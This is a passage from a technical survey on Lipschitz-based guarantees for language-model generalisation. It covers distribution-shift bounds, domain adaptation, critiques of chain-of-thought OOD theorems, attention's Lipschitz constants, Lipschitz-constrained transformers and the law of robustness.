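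Xu and Mannor have a version for samples that depend on one another, such as successive observations of a moving robot, and Sodhani and colleagues use it for their reinforcement-learning agent. This version still assumes a single process that settles into a stable pattern. It also has a fourth root in place of the square root, so halving that term takes 16 times as many samples. Sodhani and colleagues add a separate term for an unseen task, proportional to the distance between its context and a known one. They acknowledge that their results scale badly with dimension. In one of their simulations, where a cheetah had to reach a target speed, performance dropped as the target moved outside the training range.

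### When the source changes

The Lipschitz assumption gives a bound for a changed source too, and the derivation is short. Let P be the old source of prompts, Q the new one, and loss(x) the model's loss on prompt x. Imagine moving the probability in P until it matches Q. A piece that moves from x to x′ changes the loss by at most L × distance(x, x′), where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. Averaged over all the pieces, the change is at most L times the average distance moved. This holds for every way of moving the probability, including the cheapest, whose average distance is the Wasserstein-1 distance W. Hence

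expected loss under Q ≤ expected loss under P + L × W(P, Q).

The two sources don't need to share any prompts, which is an advantage over measures that compare the probability of the same prompt under both.

The bound limits only the average loss. If 90% of prompts stay the same and 10% move by 0.5, then W is at most 0.05. With L = 2, the average loss rises by at most 0.1. But that increase could fall entirely on the prompts that moved, raising their average loss by 1.

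Large shifts can make the bound vacuous. Suppose the old source produces sums of two-digit numbers and the new one sums of nine-digit numbers, with all terms equally likely. Under the value distance, W is about 1.1 billion. With constants of 1 for the model and the target, the bound on the increase in average error is 2.2 billion. The correct answers are all below 2 billion, so even a model that always answers zero would have an average error smaller than this increase.

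W is also hard to estimate from samples. In the worst case, for d above 2, the error shrinks only as n^(−1/d), for the same reason that covering numbers are large.

The constant L in this bound belongs to the loss as a function of the prompt, and the loss depends on the correct answer. If the loss is the distance between the model's output and the correct answer, L is at most the sum of the model's and the target's constants. Could the loss be Lipschitz when the target isn't? Take a prompt x that the model gets right, and any other prompt x′. The triangle inequality gives

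distance(T(x), T(x′)) ≤ distance(M(x), M(x′)) + loss(x′) ≤ (model constant + L) × distance(x, x′).

If the model and the loss are both Lipschitz, the target can't change quickly around any prompt that the model gets right. Suppose the refund prompts with and without "not" are 0.1 apart, their correct answers are 0 and 1, and the model gets one of them right. Then the Lipschitz constants of the model and the loss must add up to at least 10. Anyone who assumes a Lipschitz loss for a Lipschitz model has therefore in effect assumed a Lipschitz target too. The only exceptions are unhelpful ones, such as a model that is wrong by exactly the same amount everywhere while the correct answer jumps from one side of its output to the other.

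The derivation also assumes that each prompt has the same correct answer under both sources. If "revert" means "undo" in one office and "reply" in another, the two offices can send identical prompts, so that W is zero, but need different answers.

### Domain adaptation

The field of domain adaptation deals with learning from one source for use on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, gave its best-known bound, which has an explicit term for the "revert" problem. It applies to classifiers with two labels, chosen from a fixed class of candidates. Let D be the largest difference between the two sources in how often any two candidates disagree. Let λ be the smallest total error, old source plus new, that a single candidate can achieve. Then every candidate h satisfies

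error of h on the new source ≤ error of h on the old source + D + λ.

The proof uses the triangle inequality again. Let h* be the candidate that achieves λ. On the new source, the error rate of h is at most that of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most D higher than on the old source, where it is at most the sum of their error rates, because they can only disagree if one of them is wrong. The error rates of h* on the two sources add up to λ, so the new-source error of h is at most its old-source error plus D plus λ.

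D involves no correct answers, so unanswered prompts from the two sources are enough to estimate it. They are not enough to estimate λ, which depends on the correct answers under the new source. In the example of the two offices, if nothing else in the prompts tells them apart, every candidate must do badly for at least one of them, so λ is large even though D may be zero. The Wasserstein bound above has no such term only because it assumes that one Lipschitz target gives the correct answers under both sources.

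Ben-David, Lu and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010) that no learning method can do without these terms in general. Their learner is given examples with answers from the old source and prompts without answers from the new one. They considered three assumptions: that the two sources produce similar inputs, that λ is small, and that each input has the same correct answer under both. If one drops either of the first two, the remaining two don't guarantee success for any learning method.

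Something must be assumed about the new answers. Two worlds could have identical old examples and identical new questions, but opposite answers to every new yes-or-no question. A learner would see the same data in both worlds and make the same predictions, so in one of them it would be wrong at least half the time. A Lipschitz assumption on the target helps by ruling out such pairs of worlds when the new questions are near known examples. But if the answers are 0 and 1 and the target's Lipschitz constant is L, the assumption allows either answer to a question further than 1/L from every known example.

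### Smoothness bounds for chain-of-thought prompts

Two recent papers apply this kind of reasoning to chain-of-thought, where a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Wang, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for OOD Robustness in Transformers using Gevrey Classes*, study sources with no inputs in common. They chose the Wasserstein-1 distance because many older measures give little information in that case. They also discuss an earlier bound by Redko, Habrard and Sebban, which adds a Wasserstein distance and a joint error like λ to the old-source error. They note that this bound was meant for simple image classifiers.

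They assume that the target is Lipschitz in the input, with constant L, and that the model belongs to a Gevrey class of order s. This means that it has derivatives of every order and that these grow no faster than a certain rate. A lower s means a smoother function. If the mean squared error is at most ε on the old source and the new source is at Wasserstein-1 distance d, their theorem puts the mean squared error on the new source at no more than

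6A² × exp(−B × d^(−1/(s+1)) × log(1/d)) + 3ε + 3L²d²,

where A and B are positive constants that depend on the model, the region and s.

The theorem is false as stated. If it were true, it would be a large improvement on the Lipschitz argument, because the first term shrinks faster than any power of d as d approaches 0. In one counterexample, the model is F(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1, the target is always 0, the old source always produces 0 and the new source always produces d. The old error and L are both zero, so only the first term is left. The actual squared error is d², which exceeds the first term for small enough d, whatever A and B are.

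The mistake is in a lemma about how much a Gevrey function can change over a short distance. Its proof uses the remainder of a Taylor expansion but drops the earlier terms, including the slope. Only constant functions change as slowly as the lemma claims. The proof also makes a smaller mistake in the last term of the theorem, where it treats the average squared distance as at most the square of the average distance, when it is actually at least that large.

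A weaker result survives. On a bounded convex region of diameter R, a Gevrey function is Lipschitz with some constant L_F, and the same decomposition of the error gives

mean squared error on the new source ≤ 3ε + 3(L_F² + L²) × R × d.

This is the ordinary Lipschitz argument for squared errors. Gevrey smoothness adds nothing to it except the fact that L_F is finite.

The experiments still show how errors grow. In one, the model reads four numbers and must output their mean and then the square of the mean. The training numbers lie between 0 and 10 and have fractional parts below 0.5. The six test sets use fractional parts of 0.5 or more and shift the range upwards by 0 to 5. The error increased with the shift. The Wasserstein-1 distance, measured as the total change in the four numbers, runs from 2 to 22, far above the small distances at which the theorem guarantees rapid decay. At the largest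 shift, the target's Lipschitz constant is 7.5, so the theorem's last term alone is 3 × (7.5 × 22)² = 81,675. A model that always answered zero would have a squared error below 50,625. At the smallest shift, the same term is only 300, so the bound could still have been useful there.

For the in-context experiments, Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on prompts made of short number sequences. Three hidden constants determine how every sequence in a prompt develops, and each has four possible values, which gives 64 tasks. When they held out some combinations of constants, the error on those fell as training included more of the others. Errors were larger at the second step than at the first. When they scaled the constants by 5% to 50%, errors rose with the size of the change, and enlarging the constants raised errors more than shrinking them did.

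The paper presents the match between its theoretical curves and these errors as support for the theorem, but this is weak evidence because the constants behind the curves were "chosen solely to highlight the asymptotic shape". The distance estimate for held-out combinations is also wrong. It tends to zero as the held-out set shrinks to a single combination, even though all the probability still has to move from the training combinations to that one. So these results show that error tends to grow with the shift, as most people would have guessed, but they don't confirm a particular rate.

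### Composing familiar steps

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, take a different approach to novelty. They suppose that the whole task is new but each step is familiar, and that the same model carries out every step. A chain has T steps of k tokens each. The model always outputs its most probable token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, capped at B. Their main bound is

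expected loss on the final answer ≤ (B × k / log 2) × (sum of the expected losses on the T steps).

The argument starts from the first mistake in a chain. If the model outputs a wrong token, it gave the correct one a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that token is at least log 2, and the average loss over the step's k tokens is at least (log 2)/k. Mistakes are therefore rare on a step with low expected loss. The chance of any mistake in the chain is at most the sum of the chances at each step, and a mistake adds at most B to the final loss.

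This bound does not use distances between prompts, and it can be strong when the steps are very reliable. It is vacuous unless the step losses add up to less than (log 2)/k. For nine steps of ten tokens, that requires an average loss below 0.0077, or a typical probability above 99.2% on the correct token. Liang and colleagues prove that summing over steps is unavoidable in general. If each step independently goes wrong with probability 0.02 and no later step repairs the damage, a chain of nine steps goes wrong with probability 0.17.

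The paper assumes that the loss is Lipschitz in the model's predicted probabilities, not in the prompt. Two predictions with similar probabilities therefore have similar losses, provided the correct token is the same. Capping the loss is enough to make this true of any model, even one that assigns random probabilities to every prompt, so the assumption doesn't constrain how the model behaves on two nearby prompts. The paper uses it to estimate how many training examples the model needs. With n examples per step, the error from learning from a limited sample grows only like √(T/n), because all the steps share one model.

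The experiment testing these ideas used Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, fine-tuned to transform strings of six Greek letters, for example by reversing or rotating them. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

| Training data | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, written out | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Three-step chains, written out | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
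| Three- and five-step chains, written out | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| Three-step chains, final answer only | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |

Accuracy is clearly higher when the model writes out its steps, and the gain is largest on chains longer than any in training. The first row is closest to the theory, which assumes training on single steps alone, but its accuracy falls faster than independent mistakes would explain. If the rate of mistakes per step were constant, 91.8% accuracy after three steps would imply about 77% after nine, but the measured figure is 22.3%. Steps in long chains must be harder for this model than steps in short ones. This is probably because each written step lists the operations still to come, and the single-step examples never listed more than one, which would make the steps in long chains out-of-distribution inputs themselves.

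The paper has a second bound for this situation. For each step, it adds the largest difference, over all models in the class, between average loss on the new steps and on the training steps. This term serves the same purpose as D and λ together in the domain adaptation bound, and like λ it depends on correct answers from the new source. For a flexible class of models, it can be as large as B. Liang and colleagues don't estimate it for their experiments.

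They also tested grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They fine-tuned two small models on 30,000 problems from a related collection, selected to differ from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer. Qwen2.5-3B scored between 78.6% and 79.5%, compared with 79.2% after training on a random selection. Llama2-7B scored between 36.6% and 38.7%, compared with 39.1%. These shifts did little harm, but the training and test problems are similar in kind. Without a value for the extra term, we also can't tell whether the bound would have predicted this result.

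## Bounding how fast the model's output can change

The central inequality also needs an upper limit on how much the model's own output can change between two prompts. This limit concerns only the model's sensitivity, not whether its answers are right. For a transformer, researchers look for such a limit by bounding how much the output of each step in the network can change.

### Inside a transformer

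A transformer replaces each token of the prompt with a vector, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which each token's vector takes in information from the vectors of other tokens, and then a feed-forward step, which transforms each vector separately. Both steps add their result to the vector they started from, which is called a residual connection. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

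The feed-forward step is easy to bound. It multiplies a vector by weight matrices and applies a simple function to each coordinate between multiplications. The Lipschitz constant of a matrix is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. The functions usually chosen have Lipschitz constants of 1 or slightly more.

Attention is harder because the input determines both what the layer averages and how much weight each item gets. For token i with vector x_i, standard dot-product attention gives every token j the score

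x_i · A x_j

where A is a learned matrix. Softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The output for token i is the average of all the vectors x_j under those weights, multiplied by another learned matrix, V. In models that generate text, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

### Why attention has no global constant

In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. A one-dimensional example shows why. Each token is a single number, A and V are both 1, and the three tokens are s, −s and x, in that order.

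When x is 0, all of the last token's scores are 0, so each token gets a weight of one third and the output is 0. If x rises slightly, the token at s gains weight and the token at −s loses it. The slope of the output at x = 0 is

(1 + 2s²) / 3.

This is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and about 6,667 for s = 100. With s = 100, moving x from 0 to 0.01 moves the output from 0 to about 57.5. Since s can be as large as we like, the change in output can exceed any fixed multiple of the change in x.

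In Kim and colleagues' general one-dimensional formula, the slope is A times the variance of the tokens, plus 1 divided by the number of tokens. The further apart the other tokens are, the faster the weights shift when one token moves. The proof extends to vectors, to layers with several attention operations in parallel, and to all the common measures of a vector's length.

### Finite bounds for bounded inputs

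The counterexample needs arbitrarily large inputs, which a real model's attention layers don't receive. The vocabulary is finite, so the lengths of the embeddings are bounded. Most transformers also normalise each vector before or after every step. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. The resulting vector is never longer than a radius R that depends only on the learned numbers.

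Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *On the Regularity of Attention*, proved that attention is Lipschitz when its inputs stay within such a bounded region. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, gave a sharper bound. For a sequence of n tokens and the kind of attention used in text generation, the Lipschitz constant is at most

√3 × ‖V‖ × √(‖A‖² R⁴ (n + 1) + n)

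where ‖V‖ and ‖A‖ are spectral norms. If both norms and R are 1, the bound is about 25 for 100 tokens and 245 for 10,000 tokens. If R is 10, it is already about 1,740 for 100 tokens. For attention without the restriction to earlier tokens, Castin and colleagues also proved that the worst case really does grow with the square root of n at realistic lengths, so a better proof could not remove that growth.

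A second bound in the paper doesn't depend on length at all:

‖V‖ × (1 + 3‖A‖R²) × exp(2‖A‖R²).

With both norms and R equal to 1, this bound is about 30, which is tighter than the first bound for sequences longer than about 145 tokens. With R = 10, it is about 2 × 10^89. The vectors entering the BERT and GPT-2 layers that the researchers examined typically had lengths of 15 to 28, so the first bound is the relevant one in practice.

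Both bounds apply only to sequences with the same number of tokens, so the shorter of two prompts must be padded first.

Normalisation keeps the inputs to attention bounded, but the normalising step itself is very steep near zero. Two opposite vectors of length 0.001 are 0.002 apart. Rescaling them to length 1 puts them 2 apart, which is 1,000 times as far. Implementations usually add a small constant to the divisor, which keeps the steepness finite, though it may still be large. A complete bound therefore has to include this step or show that vectors near zero never reach it.

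### Multiplying through the layers

If one function has a constant of 2 and the next has a constant of 3, applying both changes distances by a factor of at most 6. The same rule gives an upper bound for a whole network, namely the product of the bounds for its parts. For 32 layers with a constant of 2 each, the product is

2^32 = 4,294,967,296.

If outputs range from 0 to 1, this bound rules nothing out unless the two inputs are less than about 2.3 × 10^−10 apart.

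A factor of 2 per layer is a low estimate. With a residual connection, a step outputs x + g(x), and its Lipschitz constant can be as large as 1 plus that of g. Even if g has a constant of 1, the step can double distances. A transformer layer has two such steps, so 32 layers could multiply distances by 4^32, or about 1.8 × 10^19.

The true constant may be far smaller than the product of the layers' constants. The product covers the worst case, in which every layer stretches the same change in the input by its maximum amount. Suppose odd-numbered layers double the first coordinate and halve the second, while even-numbered layers do the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product for 32 layers is about 4.3 billion. But each pair of layers cancels out, so the network returns its input unchanged and its true constant is 1. If all the layers doubled the same coordinate instead, the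 true constant would equal the product. The layers' constants are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell the two networks apart.

Kim and colleagues note that computing the constant of the whole network directly is NP-hard even for plain networks without attention, so no known method is efficient in all cases. Some methods give tighter upper bounds than the product for plain networks, but getting close to the true value remains difficult.

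### Measuring slopes at sampled inputs

It is much easier to measure how fast the model's output changes at a particular input. The Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate, and its spectral norm is the local Lipschitz constant at that point. For a smooth function on a convex region, the Lipschitz constant is the least upper bound on these norms over the region. The largest norm in a sample of inputs from the region is therefore only a lower bound on the constant.

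Random sampling can easily miss a narrow steep stretch. Suppose a function on the interval from 0 to 1 is flat except for one stretch of length 0.001, where it rises by 1. Its Lipschitz constant is at least 1,000, but an estimate based on the slopes at 100 random points will be zero about 90% of the time, because every point will miss the steep stretch.

Castin and colleagues measured the Jacobian norms of single attention layers in BERT and GPT-2, using passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news articles. In most of the cases they show, the norms grew roughly with the fourth root of the length, so a passage 16 times as long had a norm about twice as large. They then tried to find the steepest inputs by repeatedly adjusting an input to increase the norm, but this worked poorly because the search got stuck. When they instead used their theory to construct inputs,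 with one token at one point and all the others at another, the norm grew with the square root of the length, so a sequence 16 times as long had a norm four times as large.

Sampling text alone, or running the search alone, would have underestimated the worst case. However, the constructed inputs are vectors fed directly into an attention layer, and there may be no prompt that produces them. A guarantee about prompts needs the worst case over vectors that prompts can produce, which neither experiment measures. Growth on real text isn't always slow, and in pretrained GPT-2 it could be faster than the square root of the length, apparently because longer passages also led to larger vectors.

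These measurements are all about sensitivity. They involve no correct answers, so they are not evidence of accuracy on any source.

### From scores to text

Softmax, which turns the model's token scores into probabilities, is smooth. If only two tokens have any real chance, the probability of each depends on the gap between their scores, and it changes by at most a quarter as much as the gap does. So if two tokens are tied and the gap moves by 0.04, their probabilities go from 50% each to about 51% and 49%.

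When a model outputs its most probable token, a tiny change to the vectors can change the answer. Suppose the model answers the refund question with "Yes" at 50.1% and "No" at 49.9%. A tiny change that swaps these probabilities changes the answer to "No". The chosen token therefore has no Lipschitz constant as a function of vectors that can vary continuously, for the same reason that a step function has none.

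The next step starts from a text that contains "No" instead of "Yes". However close the original prompts were, the two texts now differ by a whole token, so the bound for the next step has to start from the distance between the embeddings of those two words. Each later token can add another difference. If a model writes a nine-digit sum one digit at a time, a tie at the first digit can change the answer by 100 million or more.

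If the highest-scoring token leads by m and every score changes by less than m/2, that token stays ahead. Under the Lipschitz-logit condition with L = 5 and no deviation, a token with a lead of 1 stays ahead as long as the context embedding moves by less than 0.1. The two answers are identical if this holds at every step, but a long answer has many steps where a near-tie could occur.

Sampling tokens according to their probabilities removes the jump in a statistical sense. Suppose that, for any given text so far, switching between the two prompts changes the probability of any set of next tokens by at most 0.001. These changes can add up over the length of an answer, so for a 500-token answer, the probability of any set of complete answers changes by at most 500 × 0.001 = 0.5.

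The guarantee therefore depends on what we count as the model's output in the central inequality. If the output is a set of probabilities, the model may have a useful Lipschitz constant, but the guarantee covers only the probability of the correct answer. A guarantee about the text that a user reads requires both a bound on how fast the scores change and a large enough lead for the top-scoring token at every step.

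### Building a small constant in

One can also design a model to have a small constant, rather than measure the constant of an existing model. Kim and colleagues changed the attention scores to depend on the distance between two tokens instead of their dot product. A token then gives almost no weight to distant tokens. In the one-dimensional example, with scores equal to minus the squared distance, the slope at x = 0 is about 1.4 for s = 1 and almost exactly 1 for s = 10 or s = 100. Their version has a finite constant for inputs of any size, although their bound on it still grows with the number of tokens.

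Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, went further and kept a limit on the whole network throughout training. After every training step, they constrained the weight matrices so that none could stretch a vector by more than a chosen amount. They removed normalisation, which made every remaining operation Lipschitz, and made the attention scores smaller. They also changed the residual connections. If the network has N residual steps, each one outputs

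((N − 1)/N) × x + (1/N) × g(x).

If g has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the whole step also has a constant of 1, so it can no longer double distances. If g has a constant of 2 and there are 32 steps, the product of the steps' constants is (1 + 1/32)^32, or about 2.7, compared with 3^32 for ordinary residual connections.

They trained tiny models by current standards, with 145 million parameters, on web text. Accuracy is the percentage of next tokens the model predicted correctly on text held out from training.

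| Certified upper bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% |
| 10^105 | 34.8% |
| 10^110 | 36.5% |
| 10^134 | 36.2% |
| 10^264 | 39.5% |
| None (ordinary model) | 39.4% |

The model in the fifth row matched the ordinary one after training on four times as much text. Its bound can't support any guarantee about prompts, because two different prompts are never anywhere near 10^−264 apart. Even the bound of 10 is weak. Under the distance that Newhouse and colleagues use, two token embeddings can be up to 2 apart, so replacing one token could change the scores by a root mean square of 20, enough to reverse a very confident prediction.

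The large bounds may badly overstate the models' real sensitivity. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in the model with the 10^264 bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues infer from this that their model operates far from the worst case. That is likely, but small internal values do not limit how fast the output can change.

On an easier task, the trade-off was mild. A 2-million-parameter model trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. Its loss was 1.29, against 1.47 for a published baseline that may not have been tuned carefully. The researchers also compared two small image classifiers, both about 45% accurate, with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. When they altered the images to cause mistakes, the classifier with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy. The paper measures sensitivity, and accuracy on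 data from the training source, but it doesn't test whether a smaller Lipschitz constant helps a language model on prompts from a new source.

There is some evidence that smoothness can help fine-tuned models handle new inputs. In his doctoral thesis, *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, Jukić (2025) penalised large Jacobians and large Hessians, which measure how fast the slope changes, during fine-tuning. He reports lower sensitivity to altered inputs and better accuracy on both the training source and unseen domains. But the penalty applies only at sampled inputs, so it does not guarantee a Lipschitz constant, and the models learned their task through changes to their weights rather than from a prompt.

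Newhouse and colleagues' results leave open whether a strict bound must make a model too rigid to represent useful functions. In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) address this question for models that take a query and a context. In their design, each layer moves the query a short step downhill on a convex (bowl-shaped) function. With the context fixed, a short enough step never moves two queries further apart, so each layer, and any stack of layers, has a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to the query. The constant with respect to the context is finite but need not be 1.

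They prove that such transformers can approximate any target with these two properties as closely as desired, provided the inputs stay in a bounded region. The result doesn't depend on the number of tokens. It shows what the design can represent with suitable weights and enough size, but not that training will find those weights, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on the training source or on a new one.

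The theorem also treats the context as a distribution of tokens and measures changes in it by the Wasserstein-1 distance. As with averaged word vectors, adding a single "not" to a long prompt changes the context very little by this measure. It can still reverse the correct output, so the target's Lipschitz constant must be large. The theorem allows any finite constant, but a large one makes the central inequality useless for such prompts.

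### Smoothness in the weights

Some papers use "Lipschitz" to mean a limit on how much the output or the loss changes when the model's weights change. This differs from a limit on how much the output changes when the prompt changes.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, use smoothness in the weights to bound the loss of transformers trained on many small regression tasks. With n training tasks, T examples per task and a window of S examples that the model can see at once, the gap between the trained model and the best model of the same design shrinks roughly like

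√(min(S, T) / (nT)).

The bound covers new examples from the same source as the training tasks. Liu and colleagues warn against concluding from it that the model also does as well as possible on out-of-distribution tasks.

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, trained models with a "Lipschitz-Optimizer", which limits how far each weight matrix can stretch a vector and keeps the weights near their starting values. They used it to fine-tune Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on "impossible languages", made by altering English text, for example by reversing the word order. Perplexity on test text fell by about 4% to 7%, depending on the language, and from 5.07 to 4.81 on fully reversed text.

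This is evidence about accuracy on the same source, because the test text came from the same altered language as the training text. The improvement may also be mostly faster training. The researchers report that their optimiser needed 200 steps to get as far as the ordinary one did in 500, and elsewhere in the paper the same model reaches a perplexity of 4.18 on fully reversed text without the new optimiser. Limiting the individual matrices also doesn't by itself give a useful Lipschitz constant for the whole network, because their bounds multiply and dot-product attention still needs a bound on its inputs.

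### Fitting noisy data smoothly

A final result concerns how large a model must be to fit its training data with a small constant. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n training examples with inputs in d dimensions and a model with p parameters. The answers contain random noise of variance σ². If the model's average squared error on the training examples is below σ² by some amount ε, it must have fitted part of the noise. They prove that, with high probability, its Lipschitz constant is then at least about

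(ε/σ) × √(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors.

For a million examples in 1,000 dimensions, the square root is about 32 with a million parameters, which is roughly enough to fit the data at all. Reducing it to 1 takes a billion parameters. Fitting noisy data smoothly can thus require d times as many parameters as merely fitting it.

The theorem has three main conditions. The noise variance σ² must be above zero. The model's output must not change too quickly as its parameters change, and the parameter values must not be enormous. The inputs must come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is almost constant on nearly all inputs. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property.

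To sketch the proof, suppose the answers are random, each +1 or −1. Under isoperimetry, a function with constant L has nearly the same output on almost all inputs, so the chance that it fits all n random answers is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) functions that differ noticeably from one another. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p ≥ nd/L². Rearranging that inequality gives L ≥ √(nd/p).

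Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd parameters can also be enough. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always at least 1 apart, so a function can have a separate bump around each training input, with a height equal to the recorded answer, and be zero everywhere else. This function fits every training answer, noise included, with a Lipschitz constant of order 1. But a new input from the same source will usually fall outside all the bumps, where the function outputs 0 whatever the correct answer is. The theorem is about sensitivity and error on the training examples, and a model can do well on both without being accurate on new inputs.

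The law doesn't apply to noiseless data, such as correct sums. A model with just two weights can add any two numbers with a small Lipschitz constant under the value distance. The law also doesn't apply to a model whose training stops before it starts to fit the noise. Applying it to prompts would require a separate argument that they satisfy isoperimetry. Bubeck and Sellke's own estimate for real data is that a robust classifier for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the networks then trained for the purpose had 0.1 to 1 billion. They call this kind of calculation highly speculative.

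Without isoperimetry, the requirement may be much weaker. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) includes a theorem for general input distributions, under which about n parameters may be enough to fit n examples smoothly. For these distributions, the known lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grows like n^(1/d), where d is the input dimension. It grows with n because n points in a bounded region must include some that are close together, and noise can give close inputs different answers. For a million examples, n^(1/d) is about 4 in ten dimensions and 1.15 in 100.

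Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to error on test inputs that someone has deliberately altered. More, Das and colleagues (2026) partly answer this in *Does Order Matter*. Suppose a model fits every noisy training answer exactly and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If someone moves each training input by up to 0.1, the model's output moves by at most 0.1, so its squared error is at most 0.01. But if the noise has a variance of 0.25, the average squared error on fresh examples is at least 0.25, even before anyone alters them. The model's error on fresh examples is therefore at least 25 times its error on the altered training examples, even though the fresh examples and the original training examples come from the same source.

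## What a model learns from training on smooth tasks

Developers can build a small Lipschitz constant into a model, but they usually don't do this for language models. A separate line of theory studies what models learn from ordinary training when the training tasks are smooth. In an early result, Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024) proved in *In-Context Learning with Transformers* that a single attention unit learns from its training tasks how far away a demonstration can be and still be useful. The demonstrations are the known examples in the prompt, and the model has to fill the gaps between them.

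### Regression inside a prompt

Each prompt contains n demonstrations of one hidden function f. Each demonstration pairs an input x_i, which has d coordinates, with f(x_i) plus random noise of variance σ². The prompt ends with another input x, the query, and the model has to output f(x). Every training prompt has a new function, new inputs and new noise, so memorising one function doesn't help.

The Lipschitz constant L in this theory belongs to f and limits how fast the correct answer changes when the query changes and the demonstrations stay the same. The target's constant in the central inequality also covers changes to the demonstrations, which can affect the correct answer far more. In the prompt with the made-up symbol "#", addition and multiplication may both be smooth, but editing one demonstration switches the task from one to the other.

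### Attention as an average over neighbours

As in ordinary dot-product attention, demonstration i gets the score x_i · Mx, where M is a learned matrix. The prediction is the average of the demonstrated answers, weighted by the softmax of these scores.

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and the tasks favour no direction. Collins and colleagues prove that the best M is then a multiple of the identity matrix, which we can write as 2w times the identity. For vectors of length 1,

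2w (x_i · x) = 2w − w × distance(x_i, x)².

The first term is the same for every demonstration, so it cancels when softmax divides by the total. The weight of demonstration i is therefore proportional to

exp(−w × distance(x_i, x)²).

Statisticians call this kind of prediction a Nadaraya–Watson average. Nearer demonstrations get more weight, and w determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. Demonstrations much further away than 1/√w have little influence, so 1/√w is roughly the radius of what Collins and colleagues call the attention window. The equivalence depends on all inputs having the same length, because otherwise the dot product can be larger for a long vector than for a near one.

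Suppose two tasks on the number line have the same demonstration inputs, 2, 5 and 9, and the same query, 3. In the first task, the rule is "add 3" and the demonstrated answers, 5, 8 and 12, are exact. In the second, the correct answer is always 6, but noise has changed the demonstrated answers to 9, 4 and 5. The correct answer to the query is 6 in both tasks.

| Window | Weight on 2 | Weight on 5 | Weight on 9 | Prediction for "add 3" | Prediction for "always 6" |
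|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide (w = 0.01) | 37% | 36% | 26% | 7.93 | 6.13 |
| Narrow (w = 1) | 95% | 5% | 0% | 5.14 | 8.76 |

The narrow window does better when the answers change with the input, because it leaves out distant answers. If the answers are constant but noisy, the wide window does better because the errors partly cancel.

An average always lies between the smallest and largest demonstrated answers, so the unit can fill gaps between demonstrations but can't continue a trend beyond them. With the "add 3" demonstrations, it can't output more than 12, so for a query of 20 it is wrong by at least 11.

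The unit can also be much steeper than the function it is predicting. On the number line, the slope of the prediction is 2w times the weighted covariance between the demonstrated inputs and answers. With w = 1 and a query of 7, halfway between 5 and 9, the slope is 8, whereas "add 3" has a slope of 1. A unit whose window suits tasks with a given Lipschitz constant may not have that constant, so the third check still requires a separate bound on the model.

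### How the training tasks set the window

Collins and colleagues analyse two families of tasks. Affine tasks have a constant slope in some direction, plus an offset. ReLU tasks have one slope on one side of a plane through the centre of the sphere and another on the other side, plus an offset. In training, they draw the slopes and offsets at random between −L and L, so L is the largest Lipschitz constant in the family and most tasks have a smaller one.

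Their theorem about the window uses the quantity

Λ = nL²/σ².

For ReLU tasks, the w that minimises the expected training error satisfies

Λ^(1/(d+2)) ≲ w ≲ Λ^(2/(d+2)),

where ≲ means "at most, up to a factor that depends only on d". Both limits rise with L and n and fall with σ. Steeper tasks favour a narrower window, and so do more demonstrations, because some of them are then likely to be very close to the query. More noise favours a wider window. For affine tasks the limits have the same form, with exponents 1/(d+4) and 2(d+2)/((d+1)(d+4)). The theorem requires σ² to lie between about n^(−d/2) and nL².

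A rough calculation shows where such exponents come from. In a window of radius r, every answer is within Lr of the correct one, so the squared error from using neighbours is at most L²r². The window contains about nr^d demonstrations, so averaging them leaves a squared error of about σ²/(nr^d) from noise. The two errors are equal when r^(d+2) = 1/Λ. Since r is about 1/√w, this gives w = Λ^(2/(d+2)), the theorem's upper limit.

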